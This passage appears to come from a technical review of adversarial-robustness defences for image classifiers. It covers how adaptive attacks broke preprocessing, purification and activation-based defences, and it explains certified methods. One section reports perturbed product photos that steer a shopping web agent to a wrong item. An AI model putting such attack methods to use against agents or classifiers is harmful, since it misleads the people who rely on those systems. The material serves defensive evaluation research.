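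The error-correcting defence combined several networks, each trained to predict one bit of a code for the class. At an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at this budget, which showed that their attack was too weak. They had taken the fall in accuracy as the budget grew as evidence against gradient masking. An unstable sequence of logarithms and exponentials in the implementation had hindered the attack. Removing it from the attacker's calculation and using a different loss brought accuracy below 20%, and repeated attacks aimed at each wrong class brought it below 5%.

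### 2022: random transformations

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, showed that BPDA can be a weak attack. They studied the Barrage of Random Transforms, which applies a random sequence of operations such as blurring, cropping, adding noise and JPEG compression. The original evaluation had used BPDA with the gradient of a small network trained to imitate each operation. On Imagenette, this method left the classifier with 52.3% accuracy. Replacing the network with the identity function when computing gradients reduced accuracy to 36.5%, and using the exact gradient wherever one existed reduced it to 25.2%.

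The imitation networks approximated the preprocessing steps poorly. Each output pixel could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 pixels away, so the networks could not reproduce a crop that moved pixels much further than that in a 224-pixel-wide image. The attack also passed gradients through several imitation networks in a row, so an inaccurate gradient from one could corrupt the rest.

Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest version of the defence they could, using automated search to tune the strength and frequency of 33 differentiable transformations. Accuracy on Imagenette was 70.8% under standard EOT but 6.3% under their improved attack, which averaged the logits over random draws before computing the loss, gave more weight to gradients passing through the network's shortcut connections, and combined several forms of momentum to stabilise its updates. On CIFAR-10, the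 defence retained some protection against the same attack, with 29.9% accuracy compared with 45.3% for adversarial training.

AutoAttack performed much worse than either method. Even when it averaged over 10 draws, accuracy remained at 85.5% on Imagenette and 61.1% on CIFAR-10. Its component attacks usually stop at the first misclassification, but an image that fools a randomised classifier once may not fool it on the next draw. Stalder and colleagues relied partly on an averaged AutoAttack to measure the gains from noise and filtering on large CIFAR-10 models, so the robust accuracies they report could fall considerably under an attack tuned to the defence.

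### 2024: a sort that hid the gradient

A multi-resolution ensemble called Ensemble Everything Everywhere, proposed by Fort and Lakshminarayanan in 2024, seemed a stronger candidate. It stacks noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and makes predictions from several layers of one network. A step called CrossMax then combines the predictions:

1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores.
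2. Subtract each class's highest remaining score from all of its scores.
3. Sort each class's scores across the layers and return the third highest.

The method needed no adversarial training, and attacks on it produced changes that resembled the target class, a property often found in robust networks. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, re-ran it and measured 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. They then strengthened the attack in stages, using 100 test images:

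| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| With CrossMax replaced by an average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With EOT as well | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of two attacks on each image | 10.9% | 13.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack improved most when it averaged the layers' scores instead of sorting them. With the sort, apart from the subtracted maxima, a class's score depends only on the layer ranked third, so the other layers contribute no gradient, and the layer ranked third can change at any step. Averaging gives every layer a gradient. Images that fooled the averaged version also fooled the real defence.

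Zhang and colleagues also ran a test for detecting weak attacks. The evaluator retrains the classifier's final layer so that every test image has a known adversarial input nearby, then runs the attack. The original attack passed this test only 60% of the time. Their own attack, as first reported, had a bug that allowed changes ten times the permitted size. The corrected version saves its images, and a separate program checks them against the defence.

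### Purification in 2025 and 2026

Recent defences often use generative models to rebuild the image. A diffusion purifier, for example, adds noise to the image and then removes it with a trained model, which produces a natural-looking picture. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, compared such purifiers with simpler methods for an AI agent that reads web pages. The agent had to choose a requested product from five on a shop page. The attacker could change the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255, which was visible but left the product recognisable.

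The table shows the share of 60 attacked pages on which the agent chose correctly. The unaware attacker knew the agent's model but not the defence, while the adaptive attacker computed gradients through the defence.

| Defence | Unaware attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 16/255 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion purifier, one noise level | 85.0% | 50.8% |
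| Diffusion purifier, more noise where the model looks | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| The same, with more noise elsewhere too | 89.2% | 80.8% |

JPEG compression and noise lost most of their apparent protection. Their final accuracies are below the 20% expected from guessing because the attack steered the agent to a particular wrong product. The figures are rough because there were so few pages, and the 95% interval for JPEG runs from 1.7% to 16.7%.

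The diffusion purifiers did much better, but their accuracy figures are only upper bounds. On 20 pages, tripling the number of attack steps and adding a restart cut the accuracy of the purifier with one noise level by a further 15 points. Lin and colleagues also checked for masking on ten pages, where accuracy barely changed between budgets of 8/255 and 24/255, then fell to 30–35% at 128/255. The flat stretch may indicate masking, but ten pages are too few to be sure.

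An attacker can also prepare for a range of JPEG settings without knowing which one the defender uses. Lin and colleagues tested this on questions about text in photographs, with perturbations of up to 8/255. Against attacks designed for quality settings from 60 to 95, accuracy with JPEG at quality 20 was 70.6%. Adding an attack designed for settings from 10 to 95 reduced accuracy to 58.5%.

An attacker does not always need to know which kind of purifier is in use. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, computed attacks through a fast three-step diffusion purifier, with a perturbation size of 4/255 on ImageNet-style photographs. They tested these attacks on eight other purifiers: a mean filter, noise with a Gaussian blur, JPEG, and five diffusion purifiers. Attacks that ignored purification fooled the classifier on 5% to 33% of images.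 Attacks computed through the fast purifier fooled it on 58.0% to 96.2%, including 82.2% when the defence was JPEG.

Attacks transferred much less well in the other direction. Those computed through the mean filter succeeded on fewer than 14% of images for four of the five diffusion purifiers. A perturbation that survives strong purification usually survives a simple filter too, but a filter also lets through changes that a diffusion model removes. BPDA with the identity function worked well on filters but poorly on most diffusion purifiers, which alter even clean images too much for the identity to approximate them well.

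The attacker had full access to the classifier, which stayed the same throughout the experiment. Keeping the purifier secret gave little protection against an attacker who knew the classifier, but the experiment did not test how well the attacks would transfer if both were secret. The purifiers also caused some of the errors, because they lowered accuracy on unattacked images by 2 to 13 points.

### Compression with realistic reconstruction

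Räber and colleagues argue that a codec is harder to attack when its output looks like a natural photograph. Ordinary compression leaves artefacts that the classifier rarely saw in training and that can cause errors. A codec trained for realism replaces lost detail with plausible new detail, such as leaf texture on a tree. This new detail may also hide what remains of the attacker's change.

In tests on codecs with adjustable realism, robust accuracy rose steadily with realism. Attacks on the main codec used its exact gradient, the identity function, an imitation network, and the codec's gradient at other realism settings, but none broke the high-realism version at a perturbation limit of 4/255. The loss varied about as erratically around an image at low realism as at high realism, so extra gradient masking does not seem to explain the difference in robustness.

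However, most of these attacks used only ten steps. In a test on 5,000 images, the high-realism codec's accuracy at 4/255 fell from 36.1% with 10 steps to 23.3% with 50 and 19.2% with 400. At 16/255, it fell to 1.3% with 400 steps. At both realism settings, the loss surface was about six times as variable as the bare classifier's, so some gradient masking probably remains. Realism makes the attack harder and means it needs more computation, but the accuracy after 400 steps is still only an upper bound on the codec's robust accuracy.

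### Secret pixel shuffling

Another defence shuffles the pixels into a secret order, the key, before both training and classification. A 32 × 32 image has 1,024 pixel positions and more than 10²⁶⁰⁰ possible orders, too many for an attacker to try. But some attacks don't require guessing the whole key at once.

If a defence shuffles pixels with a secret key, an attacker who knows the key and the weights can reverse the shuffle. One who knows only the weights would apply the gradient to the wrong pixels, and the attack would do little more than random noise. The defence therefore depends on how hard the key is to infer. A nearly correct pixel order may give nearly normal accuracy on clean images, whereas a nearly correct guess at a cryptographic key normally reveals nothing. An attacker could use that accuracy to improve the guess a few pixels at a time. Some schemes apply one order within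 every 4 × 4 block, which leaves only about 2 × 10¹³ possible orders.

An attacker with neither the key nor the weights can still mount a black-box attack by sending images and using the classifier's answers to estimate how its output responds to changes in the original image. These estimates already include the effect of the shuffle, so the key gives no protection against such attacks unless the defender also limits queries.

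An attacker who cannot query the network must rely on transfer from a substitute. Li and colleagues proved that shuffling does not change the distribution of training outcomes for a fully connected network. To the attacker, the secret network is therefore no different from an independently trained copy of an undefended one, and the key gives no protection beyond keeping the weights secret.

A convolutional network may learn different features from shuffled images, which could make attacks transfer to it less well, but in Ivan's experiment shuffling lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 30 points. Shuffling within small blocks can avoid this loss if the network's first layer processes each block separately, because that layer can then undo the shuffle. But the result for fully connected networks then applies to that layer, so shuffling no longer helps against transferred attacks.

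Athalye and colleagues argue that a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training method, and query the network. They accept that the attacker may not know the weights or be able to predict random draws. A shuffling key is closer to a secret weight than to a fresh random draw, because it stays fixed after training. If it leaks, the defender has to retrain the network or at least adapt its first layer.

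### Tests for a new sorting or loading defence

These failures suggest a set of tests:

- **Attack the original input through the whole system.** The attacker should know the ranking, cut-off, penalty and weights, and the budget should apply to pixels, not to Fourier coefficients or principal components. Images made for an undefended network test only transfer.
- **Try several gradients.** Use the exact derivative where it exists. For rounding or selection, compare the identity function, a smooth substitute and an average over nearby points. If the defence sorts, also attack a version that averages instead. Score every attack on the real defence.
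- **Average over enough random draws.** Increase the number until accuracy stops falling, then measure accuracy on fresh draws. For the multi-resolution ensemble, Zhang and colleagues found no consistent improvement beyond 100.
- **Change the attack's loss.** A training penalty can distort the logits, so include a loss that does not depend on their scale. Also try to make the penalised representation match that of an image from another class.
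- **Run the attack to convergence.** Add steps and restarts until accuracy levels off, and count an image as robust only if it survives every attack.
- **Use an attack without gradients.** It should not beat the white-box attack. If it does, the white-box attack needs more work.
- **Plot accuracy against the budget.** Accuracy should fall as the budget grows, and at an L∞ budget of 0.5 it should be no better than guessing.
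- **Check the attack itself.** Run it on a modified classifier with known adversarial inputs, and use a separate program to confirm that saved images stay within the budget.
- **Remove the defence and compare.** Test the same network with and without it. If training used adversarial examples, compare the result with adversarial training alone, since both thermometer encoding and k-winners-take-all made that weaker.

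## What these methods add to adversarial training and certified defences

Adding a filter, sort or penalty to an adversarially trained network, which already withstands strong attacks, usually raises accuracy by less than a percentage point. Several larger gains disappeared when the defences were tested against better attacks. Signal-processing steps have contributed more to certified defences, where noise and sorting both have a clear role.

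### The scores to beat

The table gives the best robust accuracy for each test in the RobustBench tables of Croce and colleagues, and the same model's clean accuracy. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, and Swin-L is a large vision transformer.

| Test set and budget | Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | WRN-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | WRN-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
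| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | WRN-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |

These scores have stood for some time. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found no model on the leaderboard newer than 2024.

Larger networks and better training data have each raised scores by several points. On CIFAR-10, a WRN-28-10 trained with generated images scored 60.73% in 2021, and the same architecture scored 67.31% in 2023 with images from a better generative model. The larger WRN-70-16 scored 70.69% in the same 2023 work. Scores also vary by chance. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy near 74%, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 0.9 points either way, although comparing two models on the same images is more precise.

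MIMIR, which tops the ImageNet leaderboard, combines adversarial training with ideas from mutual information, making it the entry closest to information loading. Its Swin-L model leads the next Swin-L by 0.12 percentage points, or six of the 5,000 test images. On the smaller Swin-B, MIMIR scores 55.90%, behind another adversarially trained Swin-B at 56.16%.

To measure how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy, Bunzel compared 184 models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. Under the L∞ budgets, the average drop was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Many of the CIFAR comparisons use a similar architecture rather than the same one. When only exact matches are counted, the average drop falls to 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and rises slightly to 7.9 on CIFAR-10.

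Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation. Wang, Zhou and colleagues timed CIFAR-10 training on an older graphics card, the RTX 2080 Ti, in *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness* (2025). Ordinary training of a ResNet-18 took 1.9 hours, while the adversarially trained models they compared took between 28 and 119 hours, though not all had the same architecture. The best CIFAR-10 model is far larger, and training it took nearly three times as much computation as training the largest noise-and-filter model of Stalder and colleagues.

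### MeanSparse

MeanSparse, which Amini and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no retraining. It adds a step at the activation functions of an adversarially trained network. For each channel, the step uses the mean μ and standard deviation s of the channel's values, and replaces a value z by

μ if |z − μ| ≤ αs, and z otherwise.

The idea is that small variations around the mean contribute little to accuracy but give an attacker many places to add a small push.

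In a channel with μ = 1, s = 0.5 and α = 0.2, the step flattens every value between 0.9 and 1.1 to 1. If an attacker moves a value from 1.02 to 1.08, the output stays at 1. But moving it from 1.09 to 1.11 raises the output from 1 to 1.11, so a change of 0.02 becomes a change of 0.11. JPEG's rounding also amplifies small changes near its thresholds.

The gradient is also zero in the flat band. If the channel's values are normally distributed, about 16% of them fall inside the band at this setting and provide no signal to a gradient attack. Gradient masking is therefore a concern, even though most of the gradient remains.

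Bunzel ranks MeanSparse models as the most robust on all four tests under AutoAttack, but the RobustBench tables rank each of these models below the network it was built from.

| Test | Original network | MeanSparse, AutoAttack score | MeanSparse, RobustBench table |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
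| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

The likely reason is that Croce and colleagues want their tables to show the lowest accuracy under any known attack, and they accept results from adaptive attacks alongside AutoAttack. An obvious adaptive attack on MeanSparse would ignore the flat band and use the original network's gradients.

The same happened with an earlier MeanSparse model. Amini and colleagues announced a CIFAR-10 record of 72.08%, up from 71.07% for the original network, but RobustBench now lists the MeanSparse model at 68.94%.

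In these figures, MeanSparse's apparent gain of 1.6 to 2.6 points has become a loss of 0.4 to 0.6, so there is no good evidence of any gain. The figures do not prove that MeanSparse does harm, because the original networks may have faced only AutoAttack, and a stronger attack might lower their scores too. Clean accuracy falls only slightly, by no more than 0.12 points in any of the four cases.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes another add-on that rescales activations. For an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it reports a 4.99-point gain in "ensemble accuracy" and a modest loss of clean accuracy. After MeanSparse, a gain of that size is convincing only if the attack computes useful gradients through the add-on.

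### Training a preprocessor against the full system

A learned preprocessor can make an adversarially trained classifier much easier to attack. In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested three denoising networks in front of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The attacker had full access to both the denoiser and the classifier, and an L∞ budget of 8/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.10% without a denoiser and between 16% and 19% with one.

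The denoisers were trained on attacks computed on the classifier alone. An attacker who differentiates through both networks can exploit the denoiser's own sensitivity. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, denoising more than doubled the attacked images' average L1 distance from the originals, from 7.51 to 18.68.

Zhou and colleagues trained the denoiser on attacks against the whole system. At each step, the attack searches for the image change that most disturbs the classifier's internal features after denoising. Training then adjusts the denoiser, but not the classifier's weights, so that the denoised image stays close to the clean one, the classifier gives the right label, and the internal features stay stable.

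This raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 43.25%, which recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy but is still slightly below that of the classifier alone. Placing the same denoiser in front of three other adversarially trained classifiers reduced accuracy under PGD by 1.6 to 1.8 points and raised clean accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 points.

In a variant, Zhou and colleagues trained the denoiser and classifier together, then used the denoiser with the three other classifiers. Accuracy under PGD changed by +0.6, −0.7 and −0.3 points. These results test how well the denoiser works with classifiers it was not trained with, so they do not show how well the original pair performs.

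Stalder and colleagues' noise and bilateral filter did better, adding 4 to 6.5 points under an averaged AutoAttack, although an attack tuned to the defence could shrink that gain.

### Wavelet regularisation

In *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training*, Yan, Yin and colleagues (2022) added a Haar wavelet transform after the last residual block of a WRN-34-10 and trained the network adversarially.

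The Haar transform splits each 2 × 2 block of values a, b, c, d into an average and three differences:

- LL = (a + b + c + d)/2
- LH = (a + b − c − d)/2
- HL = (a − b + c − d)/2
- HH = (a − b − c + d)/2

Yan and colleagues average the four results rather than discard the high frequencies, reasoning that averaging would balance useful detail against adversarial changes.

But the terms in b, c and d cancel in the sum, leaving 2a, so the output is a/2. With this formula, "wavelet average pooling" keeps one value from each block, halves it and ignores the other three. Other sign conventions for the transform give a different corner of the block. Keeping every second value does not filter out high frequencies, and can fold them into low ones. Any benefit must therefore come from something else, such as the smaller feature map.

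The measured benefit is very small. The closest baseline was adversarial training with carefully chosen settings and no wavelet step.

| CIFAR-10, budget 0.031 | Baseline | With the wavelet step |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87.25 ± 0.33% | 87.34 ± 0.09% |
| PGD | 54.45 ± 0.65% | 54.76 ± 0.12% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 53.63 ± 0.72% | 54.10 ± 0.14% |
| APGD, aimed at each wrong class | 51.55 ± 0.24% | 51.77 ± 0.13% |

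The two APGD gains, 0.47 and 0.22 points, are smaller than the variation between baseline runs. Results on CIFAR-100 look better, with 32.19% accuracy under PGD against 29.44% for classical adversarial training, but that comparison omits the carefully tuned baseline. Training took about 55 hours on one RTX 3090, most of it for adversarial training.

### Randomising feature statistics

The method of Wang and colleagues offers the sharpest contrast between attacks. Each channel of a feature map has a mean m and a standard deviation s for a given image. Their module shifts both at random and rebuilds the channel:

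ẑ = ŝ · (z − m)/s + m̂,

where m̂ and ŝ are the original values plus Gaussian noise. The size of the noise depends on how much the means and standard deviations vary across the current batch of images. Wang and colleagues found that attacks make images more alike in these statistics, and the noise is meant to restore the differences.

Adding the module at test time to adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks raised one network's accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack from 0.5% to 83.7%, and another's from 0.1% to 81.0%.

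This attack makes the smallest change it can, so almost any random disturbance can push its images back across the decision boundary. On CIFAR-100, one network with the module scored 59.0% under the attack and 58.8% on clean images, so the attack failed to expose the network's weaknesses. A proper test of the module would use an attack that averages over many random draws and pushes images well past the boundary.

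Wang and colleagues did run AutoAttack, but on a different version of the method. They used the random statistics to fine-tune an adversarially trained network for 20 epochs, with 15 noise settings. The original network scored 46.82%. The fine-tuned networks scored between 45.41% and 47.10%, eight of them above the original and seven below. The largest gain, 0.28 points, comes from picking the best of the 15 settings.

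Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement under AutoAttack is very limited. They attribute this to attacks aimed at particular wrong classes, because a mean and a standard deviation do not record which direction features have moved. The 83.7% figure comes from a test-time module that has no AutoAttack score, so the two results measure different defences.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses noise to provide certified robustness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) put the method in its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them, and returns the most common class.

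Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then no change with an L2 norm below

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter the result of the vote. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If nothing is known about the runner-up except that p_B ≤ 1 − p_A, the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

If the noise has σ = 0.25 and the classifier gives the same label to 99% of the noisy copies (p_A = 0.99), the certified radius is R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) = 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58, which covers the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. If only 90% of the copies agree, R falls to 0.32, below the budget.

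The proof works because the noise clouds around the original and attacked images overlap. Moving the centre of the cloud by δ can lower the winning share to no less than

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ).

The worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. In the example, a change of length 0.5 could reduce the share from 99% to 63%, which is still a majority. In this worst case, the share falls to one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ = R.

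This argument does not depend on gradients or on how the classifier works, so the classifier may contain JPEG compression, a filter or any other step, provided that the noise comes first. A defence that uses preprocessing can therefore have a guarantee. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, put a pretrained diffusion denoiser between the noise and an ordinary classifier. They certified 71% of ImageNet images at an L2 radius of 0.5, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues. The denoiser improves the result by helping the classifier recognise noisy images, which makes the vote more decisive.

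Stalder and colleagues add noise before filtering, so their method would also qualify for randomised smoothing certificates. With their noise level of σ ≈ 0.18, the classifier would have to give the same label to 99.7% of an input's noisy copies to certify an L2 radius of 0.5. They did not compute such certificates, and a single random draw of noise does not provide one.

Certification takes many runs of the network because p_A must be estimated from a finite number of votes. The table shows the largest radius that can be certified with σ = 0.25 and 99.9% confidence, which is reached only when every vote agrees.

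| Votes per image | Lower bound on p_A | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 0.95 |

More noise extends the certified radius but makes images harder to recognise. The L2 guarantee also covers L∞ attacks poorly. Changing every number in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 1.74, which is larger than any radius in the table. For a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, changing every number by 4/255 gives an L2 norm of about 6.1. The 71% certified at an L2 radius of 0.5 is therefore not comparable with the 59.68% at the top of the ImageNet leaderboard, which covers a much larger set of changes.

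### Sorting inside a bounded network

Another kind of certificate uses a bound on how fast the network's output can change. A network has Lipschitz constant K if changing the input by a distance d changes the output by at most Kd. If K is known, the gap between the top two logits gives a radius within which the prediction cannot change. More, Das and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does Order Matter* that a tight value of K is hard to compute for a deep network, so researchers often rely on looser bounds or build the limit into the architecture.

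*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2019) uses an architecture of this type. It replaces activation functions such as ReLU with GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into small groups and sorts each group. The defender restricts every weight matrix so that it cannot lengthen its input. Sorting cannot lengthen a change to its input either, so the whole network has K ≤ 1. In L2, the difference between two logits therefore changes by at most √2 times the length of the attack, and a gap of m between the top two logits certifies a radius of m/√2.

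This guarantee comes from the restriction on the weights. If the network had ten layers and each matrix could double the length of its input, the bound would become K = 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and a logit gap of 4 would certify a radius of only 0.003, even with the same sorting. ReLU also never lengthens a change, so a network with restricted weights and ReLU has the same guarantee of K ≤ 1.

Sorting lets a restricted network make better use of its limit. Suppose a layer has to compute |x|. It can turn x into the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), which has the same length as x. Sorting keeps both values and puts the larger one first, so output weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2 give exactly |x|. ReLU sets one of the two values to zero, and the best output weights of length 1 then give |x|/2. The ReLU version has half the slope, so it separates the classes by half as much and certifies half the radius.

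*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced SortNet, which applies the idea to L∞ attacks. Each neuron adds a bias to its inputs, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and computes a weighted sum. The absolute values of the weights must add up to at most 1.

A unit that sorts its inputs into (0.9, 0.5, 0.2) and weights them by (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) outputs 0.64. If an attacker raises every input by 0.03, the output also rises by 0.03. With weights of (2, 1, 1), the same change raises the output by 0.12, despite the sorting. In a network where each unit's absolute weights sum to at most 1, changing each input by at most ε moves each logit by at most ε, so a gap of more than 2ε between the top two logits certifies the prediction.

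SortNet can avoid most of the cost of sorting during training by using weights that shrink geometrically. If each input survives with probability 1 − ρ, the average of the largest surviving value is

Σ (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1) · x₍ᵢ₎,

where x₍ᵢ₎ is the ith largest input and an empty set counts as zero. Dropping inputs at random and taking the maximum therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the sorted sum. Nested dropout uses the same geometric weights, but without SortNet's limit on sensitivity.

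### What a proof costs

Certificates give a lower bound on a model's robust accuracy, and attacks give an upper bound. The best published lower and upper bounds come from different models, so the gap between them mainly shows how much accuracy a defender gives up for a proof of robustness.

On CIFAR-10 at L∞ 8/255, SortNet certifies about 40% of test images and has a clean accuracy of about 55%. The best adversarially trained model correctly classifies 73.71% of images under AutoAttack and 93.68% of clean images. At an L2 radius of 0.5, Cohen and colleagues certified 43% of images with randomised smoothing, while the best adversarially trained model correctly classifies 84.97% under attack. Later smoothing methods have narrowed that gap, partly by adding adversarial training or a denoiser.

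Part of the loss comes from the limit on sensitivity. More and colleagues cite a theorem showing that, for a broad class of data, a network with a small Lipschitz constant needs far more than n × d parameters to fit n noisy examples in d dimensions. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, n × d is about 154 million. The network may need fewer parameters in practice, because real images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, but the theorem suggests that a smooth fit takes a much larger network than an ordinary fit does.

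The defences differ in when they need extra computation. Adversarial training needs it only during training, and the finished network runs once per image. Smoothing can use ordinary training on noisy images, or a pretrained denoiser and classifier, but may need up to 100,000 runs to certify one image. GroupSort and SortNet certify an image in a single run, but their weights are restricted and their clean accuracy is much lower.
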